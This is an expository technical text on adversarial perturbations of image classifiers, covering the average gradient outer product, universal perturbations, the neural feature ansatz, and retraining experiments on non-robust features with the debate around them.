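A single image can have dozens of adversarial directions, many of which may change the output only for that image. A direction that changes the output on thousands of images is better evidence about the network as a whole. The average gradient outer product ranks directions by their effect on the output across a dataset, much as the covariance matrix ranks them by variance.

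### The average gradient outer product

For a network output $f$, such as a class score or the loss, the average gradient outer product is

$$G=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x)\,\nabla f(x)^\top\big].$$

A step of length $\varepsilon$ along a unit direction $v$ changes the output by about $\varepsilon\,v\cdot\nabla f(x)$. Squaring this and averaging over the images gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+\varepsilon v)-f(x))^2\big]\approx\varepsilon^2\,v^\top G\,v .$$

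The covariance matrix $C$ ranks directions by $v^\top C v$, which measures how much the data vary along $v$, and $G$ ranks them by how much the output changes. To first order, the top eigenvector of $G$ has the largest average squared effect on the output of any unit direction, so it is a natural candidate for a universal perturbation. The diagonal entries of $G$ rank individual pixels in the same way.

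A singular value decomposition of the stacked gradients gives the eigenvectors. Jetley and colleagues found directions in a similar way from stacked DeepFool perturbations. For a network with several outputs, one averages $J^\top J$, where $J$ is the Jacobian.

In the two-pixel classifier from the linear theory, every image has the same gradient $w$, so $G=ww^\top$ and its top eigenvector is the adversarial direction. The squared effect of a unit step is $2^2=4$ for contrast and $0.04^2=0.0016$ for brightness, a ratio of 2,500. But among images of one class, brightness has a variance of 100 and contrast has a variance of 1. Multiplying each squared effect by the variance gives each axis's contribution to the variance of the output, which is 4 for contrast and 0.16 for brightness, a ratio of only 25. Sensitivity alone therefore exaggerates how much a classifier relies on low-variance directions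 when it sorts ordinary images.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Subspace of Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference between the two matrices with the function $x_1-x_2-1$ on a square of evenly spread points. The top eigenvector of $G$ points along $(1,-1)$. They give $(1,1)$, a direction in which the function is constant, as the first principal component, but they computed it without subtracting the mean. With the mean subtracted, the points vary equally in every direction, so there is no unique first component. The example therefore doesn't show that sensitive directions are generally perpendicular to leading components.

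### One perturbation for many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, searched for such a perturbation directly. Their algorithm starts with $v=0$ and works through a set of images. Whenever adding $v$ does not change an image's label, DeepFool finds the smallest further step that does, and the algorithm adds this step to $v$. It then moves $v$ back inside the size limit.

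"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" describes a single perturbation for each of six networks, computed from 10,000 ImageNet training images and limited to changing each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. On 50,000 other images, these perturbations had fooling rates between 77.8% and 93.7%. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, half the number of classes, had a fooling rate above 30% on GoogLeNet. On networks other than the one they were computed for, the perturbations had fooling rates of 39% to 74%, with the highest rates between similar architectures.

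To explain why one perturbation can change the labels of many images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the direction of the shortest perturbation for each of many images and computed the singular values of the resulting matrix. The values fell much faster than those for random directions, so the decision boundaries near different images have similar orientations. They then drew a random vector from the span of the first 100 singular vectors and scaled it to about 4% of the length of a typical image. It changed the labels of 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space. The perturbation from their algorithm, at the same length, changed 85%.

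A rough linear estimate suggests why the random vector from the subspace did not do better. Most images reportedly lay about 50 units from a boundary, and the vector was 2,000 units long. If the subspace contained the shortest perturbations, the vector's component along any one of them would typically be $2000/\sqrt{100}=200$ units. But that component would point away from the boundary for half the images, and about 40% would cross it. The estimate fails for noise spread over the whole space, where it predicts almost no label changes but the measured rate was 10%.

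The sign matters because an eigenvector specifies a line but not which way to move along it. In a linear classifier with two classes, a given step pushes every image towards the same class, so it can fool only the images of the other class. With a thousand classes, one perturbation can fool a larger share of the images. On GoogLeNet, the universal perturbation moved most images into a few dominant labels, which few images had to begin with.

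A network can have more than one universal perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues produced five for GoogLeNet by shuffling the images differently, and no pair had a normalised dot product above 0.1. The five could still share a subspace of a few hundred dimensions, since random vectors in a space of that size have similarly small dot products. The researchers also retrained one network using a pool of ten universal perturbations, then computed a new perturbation for the retrained network. The fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, and repeating the procedure did not lower it further.

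Training can also affect the singular values of stacked perturbations. In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), the singular values for MNIST fell quickly for an ordinary network and more slowly for an adversarially trained one. This suggests that adversarial training may spread a network's remaining sensitivity over more directions, although MNIST is a very simple dataset. The paper's universal perturbations, one for each class, lay close to the first few singular vectors.

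### Singular vectors of hidden layers

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, attacked a hidden layer instead of the output. If $J_i(x)$ is the Jacobian of layer $i$'s activations, a small perturbation $\delta$ changes them by about $J_i(x)\delta$. They looked for the perturbation that maximizes

$$\sum_{x}\|J_i(x)\,\delta\|_q^q\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|\delta\|_p=\varepsilon .$$

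With $p=q=2$, the solution is the top eigenvector of the layer's average $J_i^\top J_i$. They used $p=\infty$ and $q=10$ to suit a limit on each pixel value. The stacked Jacobians of 64 images would take about 30 terabytes to store, so their method never forms the matrix. It repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by the matrix and its transpose, rescaling each time, until the vector converges to the singular vector.

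With the same limit of 10 on the change to each pixel value, a perturbation computed from 64 images fooled VGG-19 on 60% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. One computed from 16 images fooled it on 56%. The best rates for VGG-16 and ResNet-50 were 52% and 44%. The calculation uses no labels or class scores, so a large effect on a hidden layer can be enough to change the final label.

The size of that effect did not reliably indicate which layer to attack. In VGG-16, a layer with a singular value of 6,283 had a fooling rate of 50%, while an earlier layer with a singular value of 1,166 had a rate of 52%. Much of the change may have little effect on later layers, and singular values from layers of different sizes are hard to compare.

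The perturbations from early layers looked like fields of edges. Khrulkov and Oseledets noticed that they closely resembled published images that strongly activate GoogLeNet's edge-detecting neurons. They suggested that the perturbations fool other networks because all of these networks detect edges. The resemblance supports a link to learned features, but only to very simple ones. It is also partly a result of the methods used, since both look for inputs that change a hidden layer as much as possible.

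### Active subspaces

An active subspace is the span of the leading eigenvectors of $G$. Engineers developed active subspaces to simplify functions of many variables, and Cui and colleagues applied them to neural networks. At each hidden layer, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations and counted how many of the largest eigenvalues made up about 90% of the sum of all the eigenvalues. For four layers of a CIFAR-10 VGG-19 network, with 8,192 to 16,384 neurons each, the counts were 105, 84, 54 and 36.

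They then cut the network at one of these layers, kept 50 active directions, and replaced the rest of the network with a quadratic polynomial. At the last of the four layers, this lowered accuracy by 0.63 points from 93.28%, before any retraining. The combination did better than using principal components of the same activations or a simpler final classifier. As in the projection tests, the active directions had an advantage because they came from the same network whose outputs they were used to reproduce.

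ResNet-110 did not compress as well, because its eigenvalues fell more slowly. Cui and colleagues suggest that its skip connections cause this slower fall. Each block adds its result to its input, so the derivative contains an identity matrix, which scales every direction equally. The number of active directions therefore depends partly on architecture.

One eigenvector of $G$ was not enough to produce a universal perturbation, because it describes only the first small step. Cui and colleagues therefore added a step to the perturbation, recomputed the top eigenvector at the shifted images that still had their original labels, and repeated. The table compares their perturbations on test images with random noise and with perturbations from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' algorithm. All perturbations have a length of 10.

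| Dataset | Repeated active-subspace steps | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 73.3% | 49.1% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 59.9% | 17.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.5% | 77.4% | 52.0% |

The gap between the first two columns may be smaller in practice, because Cui and colleagues stopped the rival algorithm after ten passes. These perturbations are also large, since random noise of the same length changed half of the CIFAR-100 labels.

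### When a few directions are enough

Dohmatob and colleagues proved how large the leading eigenvalues must be for a small subspace to contain successful perturbations. They scale every gradient to length one, so that images with large gradients do not dominate the average. Let $\eta(x)$ be the scaled gradient, and let $s_k$ be the sum of the first $k$ eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of these vectors. For any $\alpha<\sqrt{s_k}$, the subspace $V$ spanned by the first $k$ eigenvectors satisfies

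$$P\big(\|\Pi_V\,\eta(x)\|_2<\alpha\big)\ \le\ \frac{1-s_k}{1-\alpha^2}.$$

The share of a gradient's squared length that lies outside $V$ averages at most $1-s_k$. Because this share can't be negative, a small average means it can be large for only a small fraction of images. If 100 eigenvectors give $s_k=0.9$, then for at least 87% of images, the gradient's projection onto $V$ is at least half as long as the gradient itself. For those images, the linear formula gives a perturbation within $V$ that is at most twice as long as an unrestricted one.

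This is the alignment condition in their lower bound on the fooling rate. They also proved a matching upper bound for convex functions $f$. If at most a share $\tilde\alpha$ of each image's gradient length lies in the subspace, then perturbations of length $\varepsilon$ can fool only images whose estimated distance to the boundary is below $\tilde\alpha\varepsilon$. Both results allow a different perturbation for each image, so they describe a universal perturbation, up to its sign, only when $k=1$.

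Another of their theorems shows that universal perturbations can exist without any shared structure in the gradients. If the images in a class are spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, almost all of them lie close to its surface. Shifting them all in any one direction by $\varepsilon$ times the radius moves at least a fraction $1-e^{-\varepsilon^2 d/8}$ of them outside the ball. For ImageNet's 150,000 dimensions and $\varepsilon=0.04$, that is practically every image. But in an experiment by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, random noise of about that relative length changed only 10% of labels. Real classes evidently do not fill such balls, and the success of the universal perturbations in that experiment depends on their direction.

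### The neural feature ansatz

Sensitive directions shared across images are stronger evidence about learned features if they match something inside the network. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) propose in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* that these directions match the network's weights.

The first layer of a fully connected network multiplies the image by a weight matrix $W$. A unit step along $v$ changes the result by $Wv$, whose squared length is $v^\top W^\top W v$. The Gram matrix $W^\top W$ therefore ranks directions in image space by how strongly the first layer amplifies them. If $h$ stands for the rest of the network, then $f(x)=h(Wx)$, and the chain rule gives

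$$\nabla f(x)=W^\top\nabla h(Wx),\qquad G=W^\top K\,W,\qquad K=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla h\,\nabla h^\top\big].$$

This means that in any network, trained or untrained, a direction the first layer ignores cannot affect the output. The neural feature ansatz is the much stronger claim that training makes $W^\top W$ proportional to $G$. The first layer would then amplify each direction in proportion to its average squared effect on the final output. Radhakrishnan and colleagues make the same claim for every later layer, using gradients with respect to that layer's input. If the ansatz holds, someone who cannot see a network's weights can still use its gradients to find which input patterns its first layer has learned to pick out.

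They trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 classification tasks with tabular data. After training, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. Subtracting the starting weights before computing the Gram matrix and starting the first layer close to zero both raised the correlation. On four tasks with photographs of faces from the CelebA dataset, such as detecting a smile or a necktie, the first-layer correlation was between 0.970 and 0.998, and the top eigenvectors of the two matrices looked identical when displayed as pictures.

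In other experiments, they displayed the diagonals of the matrices as pictures, which shows the pixels that matter most:

- A network that detects glasses developed a pattern in the shape of glasses. One with a fixed first layer did not, and it made more errors on new images.
- Networks that saw a CIFAR-10 photograph joined to an MNIST digit relied on the digit.
- When trucks had a gold star in one corner and planes a black one, the network relied on the star alone.
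- A network that detects lipstick, with 90.79% accuracy, turned out to rely on the eyes. Giving everyone the same person's lips lowered its accuracy by 3.66 points. Replacing the eye pixels that the matrix marked as important lowered it by 27.22 points.

The lipstick test is the most convincing because it checks the effect of changing the images. It confirms that the average gradient outer product can expose a feature nobody expected the network to use.

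Another of their results helps test whether the directions are properties of the data or of one particular network. They trained new networks on only the 2% of pixel values (553 of 27,648) that the first layer of a trained network amplified most. Accuracy on the face tasks consistently improved, so the selected pixels carry class information that a second network can learn from. A comparison with equal numbers of random pixels or principal components would show how much of the gain came from how the pixels were chosen.

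The second result uses a kernel machine, which predicts an image's label from its distances to the training images and normally learns no features. Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured distance as $\sqrt{(x-z)^\top M(x-z)}$, with $M$ starting as the identity matrix. They fitted the model, computed its average gradient outer product, used that as the new $M$, and repeated the process. On 12 face tasks, the top eigenvector of $M$ had a correlation above 0.99 with that of a neural network's first layer. A kernel machine has no random starting weights, so this shared direction must come from the labelled images and whatever assumptions the two kinds of model have in common.

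The shared direction may still be a principal component. Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that their eigenvectors strongly resemble those of two older face recognition methods, EigenFace, which uses the principal components of face images, and FisherFace, which also uses the labels. For two classes, FisherFace finds the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$ of the linear theory.

### How gradient descent aligns the two matrices

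The ansatz is exact in a few special cases. One is when only the network's first layer is trained, starting from zero, on a single image $x$. Every update is then a vector times $x^\top$, so both $W^\top W$ and $G$ are multiples of $xx^\top$. With many images, the same argument works for one step of gradient descent. If the two classes are equally common, with labels $+1$ and $-1$ and a starting output of zero, the only direction learned in that step is the difference between the class means. This is also the direction of the nearest-centroid classifier, from which Tanay and Griffin measured tilt.

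Radhakrishnan and colleagues also prove the ansatz for any first layer if the inputs are Gaussian and the later layers are infinitely wide with independent random weights. In that case $K$ is proportional to the identity matrix on average, so the match requires no learning. None of these cases covers a deep network whose layers have all trained together for many steps.

In *Feature learning as alignment*, Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024) measured the match between the weights and the matrix $K$ in ordinary training. They used cosine similarity, which lies between 0 and 1 for matrices of this kind. In one experiment, the label depended on only five of the inputs, and the similarity after training was 0.93. $K$ was far from the identity. When they replaced its eigenvectors with random ones and kept its eigenvalues, the similarity fell to 0.53. So the match depends on an alignment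 between the weights and $K$, though a similarity of about 0.5 can arise without any alignment.

Gradient descent produces this alignment because of the form of its updates. For one image with loss $L$ and learning rate $\eta$, the update to the weights is

$$-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\,\nabla h(Wx)\,x^\top .$$

The vector $\nabla h(Wx)$ shows which hidden units the later layers are sensitive to, and $K$ is the average of exactly these vectors' outer products. Each update therefore strengthens the weights into units that already have a large effect on the output. Let $\bar W$ be the change in the weights since the start. Both $\bar W^\top\bar W$ and $\bar W^\top K\bar W$ begin at zero, and their first non-zero derivatives with respect to training time are

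$$2X^\top D\,\mathcal K\,D X\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2X^\top D\,\mathcal K^2 D X .$$

The rows of $X$ are the training images, $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the derivatives $\partial L/\partial f$, and $\mathcal K$ contains the dot product of the vectors $\nabla h$ for every pair of images. The two expressions differ only by an extra factor of $\mathcal K$, and they often give very similar results because $\mathcal K$ and $\mathcal K^2$ have the same eigenvectors. Beaglehole and colleagues prove that the correlation between the two expressions approaches 1 at the start of training for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, if the inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere.

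The theory also predicts a weak match when the starting weights are large, because they hide the changes that training makes. In experiments with large starting weights, $W^\top W$ stayed close to the identity matrix and $G$ only slightly reflected the relevant inputs. Beaglehole and colleagues also built a dataset to separate the two derivatives, and the correlation at the start of training fell as far as they had calculated. They then fixed the size of each layer's updates so that the first layer had to move far from its starting weights. This brought the match close to 1 even with large starting weights, and the learned features improved.

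The proportionality in the ansatz is therefore approximate, and how closely it holds depends on the starting weights, the data and the architecture. Its interpretation is more open to dispute. Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe the average gradient outer product as the mechanism by which networks learn features. The later analysis supports the more modest claim that gradient descent changes the weights and the gradients together and makes them resemble each other. On either interpretation, when a network's weights have moved far from their starting values, its sensitive directions are good evidence about what its first layer has learned.

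### Low-rank perturbations and directions without gradients

Two papers from 2026 look for small sets of sensitive directions in other ways. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that adversarial perturbations have low rank, using the same linear approximation as DeepFool. Under that approximation, the shortest perturbation is a combination of class-score gradients, so it lies in a space with at most as many dimensions as there are classes. For ImageNet, that is at most 1,000 of about 150,000 input dimensions.

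This limit applies to one image at a time. Gradients differ between images, so the perturbations for a whole dataset could still span the entire input space. The argument also holds for an untrained network, because it depends only on the number of outputs.

Liu and colleagues also measured how attacks change the singular values of the images themselves, and found that about 70% of the relative changes on ImageNet were concentrated around zero. This measurement, too, describes structure within each image, so their attack experiments are better evidence of shared directions. In those experiments, they learned a low-dimensional space from a reference model's gradients on unrelated images, then confined attacks on other models to that space. The attacks had access only to the target models' outputs, and restricting them to this space made them more efficient and more successful.

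Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, find sensitive directions without differentiating with respect to the input. Their method is for networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. If $z_\ell$ is the input to the units of layer $\ell$, then

$$\max(0,z_\ell)=(I-v_\ell v_\ell^\top)\,z_\ell ,$$

where $v_\ell$ is a unit vector along the negative part of $z_\ell$. For a given image, each layer of units thus acts as the identity minus a single direction. Multiplying out all the layers gives one linear map that is the same for every image, plus a correction that depends on the image. With $L$ weight layers, the correction responds to at most $L-1$ directions in the input. These are the vectors $v_\ell$ carried back to image space through the transposed weights, $W_1^\top\cdots W_\ell^\top v_\ell$.

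For a convolutional MNIST network, this gave seven directions per image out of 784 dimensions. A strong attack, with perturbations up to a tenth of the image's length, fooled the network on 28.01% of test images. When Johnson and Rim removed the seven directions from the perturbations, the rate fell to 9.20%. Removing seven random directions lowered it only to 25.42%.

The random directions contain about 1% of a typical perturbation's squared length, yet removing them undid roughly a tenth of the successful attacks, so some perturbations must end only just past the boundary. The larger drop from removing the seven directions therefore shows that they matter, but not that they contain two thirds of the perturbation.

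Moving images straight along the seven directions worked less well, fooling the network on 7.79% of images with steps up to three times as long as the attack's. Random directions fooled it on 1.88%. Johnson and Rim explain that their directions do not depend on the label. The network amplifies changes along these directions, but an attack needs the direction of the nearest decision boundary, and the two "coincide only approximately". The same caution applies to hidden-layer singular vectors and to the average gradient outer product of a class score. Because the seven directions change from image to image and the experiments used only MNIST, these results do not establish a subspace common to all images.

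### What averaging hides

An average over images can misrepresent the features a network uses. Suppose the network uses one feature in half the images and another in the rest, and the gradients for the two groups have equal length and are 60 degrees apart. The top eigenvector of $G$ then lies halfway between them, 30 degrees from each. If the gradients are perpendicular, the two leading eigenvalues are equal, so any mixture of the two directions is also an eigenvector.

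The average also gives more weight to common features and large gradients. A feature that matters in only 1% of images gets an eigenvalue 100 times smaller than an equally influential one that matters in all of them. If $f$ is the loss, images that the network classifies confidently and correctly have tiny gradients, so a few difficult images can determine the result. Because the gradients are squared, a pattern that always raises the output contributes the same to $G$ as one that raises it on half the images and lowers it on the rest.

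Variation in position is a further difficulty. The most striking pictures come from data in which the relevant pattern is in roughly the same place in every image, such as the star in the corner or the faces in CelebA. In most photographs, an ear or a wheel can appear anywhere, and each position gives a different gradient.

In an extreme case, the eigenvectors of $G$ do not depend on which features the network has learned. Suppose that grey-scale objects are equally likely to appear at every position, that the network gives the same output wherever they appear, and that each picture wraps around at its edges. Shifting all the images then leaves $G$ unchanged, and every matrix with this property has sine and cosine waves as eigenvectors. The covariance matrix of the images has the same property and so the same eigenvectors. The sensitive directions would therefore match the principal components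 even if the network had learned nothing from the variation in the data. Only the eigenvalues, which determine the order of the waves, could show whether the directions the network is most sensitive to differ from those in which the images vary most.

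## Retraining on adversarial perturbations

The retraining experiment by Ilyas and colleagues tests whether a network's adversarial directions reflect its labelled training images or only quirks of the network itself.

### Learning from wrongly labelled images

The experiment has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, a ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and use projected gradient descent to find a perturbation, at most 0.5 in length, that moves the classifier's answer to the target.
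3. Replace the image's label with the target class.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the perturbed images and new labels, then test it on unmodified test images with their true labels.

The perturbations are nearly invisible. To a person, the new training set looks like a collection of ordinary photographs with mostly wrong labels.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets either at random or by shifting each class to the next one on the list. Random targets are unrelated to what a picture shows. With shifted targets, every picture labelled "deer" shows a cat, so the visible content predicts the training labels perfectly. But a network that relied on that content would label clean cats "deer" and get every test image wrong.

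| Training data | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, shifted targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad animal classes. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time on either dataset.

The experiment is evidence about the data because the new network is tested on clean images. A network can learn any pattern that the perturbations add consistently, even a meaningless one. But if the pattern for "deer" were only a quirk of the first network, clean photographs of deer would not contain it, and the new network would do no better than chance on them.

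The two-pixel example from the linear theory shows how this works. Give every image a random label $t=\pm1$ and add $\varepsilon t\hat w$, a small step along the adversarial direction towards that label. The means of the two relabelled classes then differ by $2\varepsilon\hat w$, and the covariance within each class is $C$, the pooled covariance of the original images. The formula for the best weights gives

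$$w_{\text{new}}\propto C^{-1}\hat w .$$

The new classifier is 83% accurate on clean images with their true labels, compared with 85% for the original. The size of $\varepsilon$ does not matter, as long as there are enough images to detect the difference between the means. The new classifier would be right only half the time on clean images if the true classes did not differ along $\hat w$ and $\hat w$ were uncorrelated with the other directions.

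Ilyas and colleagues also made perturbations with an adversarially trained network, whose answers rarely change under such small perturbations. The new network's accuracy on clean images fell to 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with shifted ones. In the shifted case, it gave 65.5% of clean images the shifted label, so it had mostly learned the visible content. The network trained on the ordinary network's perturbations did so for only 16.2%, so it had relied more on the perturbations than on the visible content.

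The results also held on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later to check whether progress on CIFAR-10 was real. Accuracy there was 55% with random targets and 44% with shifted targets.

### Robust and non-robust training sets

If vulnerability comes partly from features in the data, removing those features should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network to decide which ones to keep. Let $g(x)$ be the activations in the network's last hidden layer. For each training image $x$, they started from another training image chosen at random and adjusted its pixels to solve

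$$\min_{x_r}\ \|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2 .$$

The new image $x_r$ received the label of $x$. It matches $x$ in the features the network uses, and whatever else remains from the starting image is unrelated to the label. This procedure produced the robust dataset when used with an adversarially trained network, and the non-robust dataset when used with an ordinary one. Images in the non-robust dataset still look mostly like their random starting images, so their labels appear wrong.

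| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, length 0.25 | Under attack, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

Ordinary training on the robust dataset, without any attacks during training, produced a partly robust network. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) use this result as a counterexample to explanations that attribute vulnerability entirely to batch normalisation, gradient descent or a particular architecture, since the same ingredients gave a much more robust network when the training images changed.

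The 87.68% accuracy for the non-robust dataset is weaker evidence about small perturbations because the procedure limited each pixel to its valid range but did not limit the total change to the image. Accuracy was also lower, at 45.60%, when the procedure started from random noise instead of photographs.

### Faint traces of visible features

When the targets are random, the result has another possible explanation. A perturbation towards "frog" might make a picture slightly greener or add a trace of a frog's outline. If thousands of images contained such a trace, a network could learn from it even if it were too faint to change what a person sees.

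In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found that robust features could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy obtained with random targets. Ilyas and colleagues obtained 25.2% accuracy with perturbations from a robust network, which also suggests that traces of robust features in the perturbations have some effect.

Engstrom and colleagues accept this and explain why shifted targets largely avoid the problem. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and a perturbation can change it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature's average product with the label is zero before the attack and 0.1 afterwards, so a network can learn from it. With shifted labels, every cat is labelled "dog". The attack only raises the average product from $-1$ to $-0.9$, so a network that learned from the feature would still be wrong on clean images.

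The 43.7% accuracy with shifted targets is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3% with random targets. The shifted-target result is also evidence against Goh's mixtures of useful and useless features, since an attack on such a mixture would reverse only the useless part.

### Other images and other perturbations

In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) repeated the procedure with three datasets and several kinds of perturbation, and found the same effect well beyond the original setting. In the table, "few pixels" means the attack could change only a small number of pixels. The last column shows results for perturbations added to random noise instead of photographs.

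| Dataset | Euclidean, random targets | Euclidean, shifted | Few pixels, random | Few pixels, shifted | Euclidean, on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 28.4% | 0.71% | 27.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 10.5% | 1.31% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 54.9% | 16.8% | 10.2% |

Changes to even a few pixels can carry class information if a network helps choose the pixels. On CIFAR-10, networks retrained on such changes reached 54.9% accuracy with random targets and 16.8% with shifted targets. This does not show that single pixels are good features in general, because the attack can choose different pixels for each image.

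Noise images contain no objects, so nothing in the background can accidentally match a label. Networks trained on perturbed noise still learned something about digits and clothing, but their accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at chance. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may be too unlike photographs for what the networks learn to transfer.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, used random targets on five medical datasets. Networks trained on the relabelled images averaged 59.24% accuracy per class on PathMNIST, a set of tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays with two classes, they reached 81.62%. Because the targets were random, faint traces of visible features may explain some of this accuracy.

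Mouton and colleagues' comparison of ordinary and adversarial training does not have that problem. On PathMNIST, the ordinary network was 88.55% accurate and the adversarially trained one 76.08%. When they corrupted the test images with blur, noise, compression and similar changes, the ordinary network fell to 24.89% and the adversarially trained one only to 45.78%. Non-robust features thus appear to be real regularities of a dataset that depend on how the images were made or processed and need not describe anything lasting about the tissue.

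Non-robust features may mislead a network even on unmodified images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies clean test images on which adversarially trained networks outperform ordinary ones and argues that non-robust features cause the ordinary networks' errors. Such images are weak evidence by themselves, since any two networks with different errors will each be right on some images the other gets wrong.

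### Perturbations that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that a network can have adversarial directions of another kind as well. The method tries to fool one network $f$ while leaving ten others, trained from different starting weights, convinced of the original class $y$. Each step is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^t-\alpha\big(\nabla_x L(f,x^t,y_{\text{target}})+\mathbb{E}_i[\nabla_x L(f_i,x^t,y)]\big)\Big),$$

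which is projected gradient descent with an extra term, in which $f_i$ is one of the ten other networks.

A two-class linear classifier shows why this works. Suppose the weights of $f$ are $s+u$, where $s$ is common to all the networks and $u$ is specific to $f$. The attack on $f$ pushes along $s+u$, while the ten other networks together push back along $s$. If the two pushes are equally strong, the $s$ terms cancel and only $u$ is left. A step along $u$ can fool $f$ but has no effect on a network whose weights are perpendicular to $u$.

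Nakkiran applied ordinary projected gradient descent and the new method to CIFAR-10 with shifted targets. In the table, "transfer" is how often the perturbation also moves a freshly trained network to the target class. The last two columns give results for a network trained on the perturbed images and tested on clean ones.

| Attack | Fools $f$ | Transfer | Answers with the true label | Answers with the shifted label |
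|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, maximum norm | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, maximum norm | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, Euclidean | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the original network almost every time, but the new network learned the visible content instead. Adversarial directions can therefore be nearly useless to other networks, and measuring only $f$'s sensitivity would not reveal this.

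The accuracies of 2.5% and 2.8% may exaggerate the difference, though. The method favors changes that make the original class clearer to the other ten networks. These changes may add features of that class, which a network trained on the shifted labels would learn to associate with the wrong class. Random targets would remove this effect, and chance accuracy would then be stronger evidence that the perturbations contain no class information.

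The Euclidean perturbations were also up to 2.5 long, five times the limit Ilyas and colleagues used. The experiment shows that some directions are specific to one network, but not how much they contribute to the shortest perturbations.

Nakkiran gives another example in which the data have no fragile features. Each image is all black or all white, with pixel values near $-1$ or 1 and slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel value. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel value. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, but fitting the wrong labels then made it vulnerable.

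Engstrom and colleagues reply that they meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing every defect from a network would not make it robust. They also cite the shifted-target result, in which the new network followed the perturbations more often than the visible content, as evidence that ordinary attacks contain more than a small trace of useful features.

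Nakkiran's own replication only partly supports that last argument. With Euclidean perturbations, the new network gave the true label 33.2% of the time and the shifted label 27.3%. With maximum-norm perturbations, it gave the true label 23.7% of the time and the shifted label 40.4%. How heavily a new network relies on the perturbations therefore depends on the attack and the training, although both true-label accuracies are well above chance.

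*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adopts the same division, distinguishing adversarial samples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that do not. The search method therefore matters when using adversarial directions to study a network, because ordinary gradient attacks follow both the useful parts of the gradient and the parts peculiar to that network. One can separate the two only by using other networks.

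Eric Wallace, another contributor to the discussion, proposed that the new network copies the old one, which is known as distillation. Wallace's experiments showed that networks can learn useful classifications from labels that look wrong even when the images contain no adversarial perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues answer that their result holds across architectures, so the perturbations can't be transmitting the old network's weights. They must be transmitting features, and the new network does well on clean images only if those features generalise. On this view, distillation describes the result and is not a rival explanation. It does mean that the perturbations can contain only class information that the old network had already learned.

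### Transfer between networks

Separately trained networks often make the same mistake on the same perturbed image. If this happens because they learned the same features, a network that learns well from another network's perturbations should also be easy to fool with them.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on shifted-target images made with a ResNet-50 and measured each one's accuracy on clean images. They also trained each architecture normally and measured how often the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled it. Architectures with higher accuracy in the first test were fooled more often in the second. Five architectures is a small sample, but Engstrom and colleagues note that Nakkiran's perturbations, which hardly transfer and from which networks learn almost nothing, fall on the same trend line.

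Transfer alone would be weaker evidence, because similar architectures may share sensitivities unrelated to the classes. Retraining rules out this explanation because the new network has to recognise clean images.

The shared features may not differ in kind from the ones that people see. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones. As evidence, they report that attacks computed on robust classifiers transfer better than attacks computed on ordinary ones. If ordinary networks used only patterns that robust networks ignore, perturbations from a robust network should have little effect on them.

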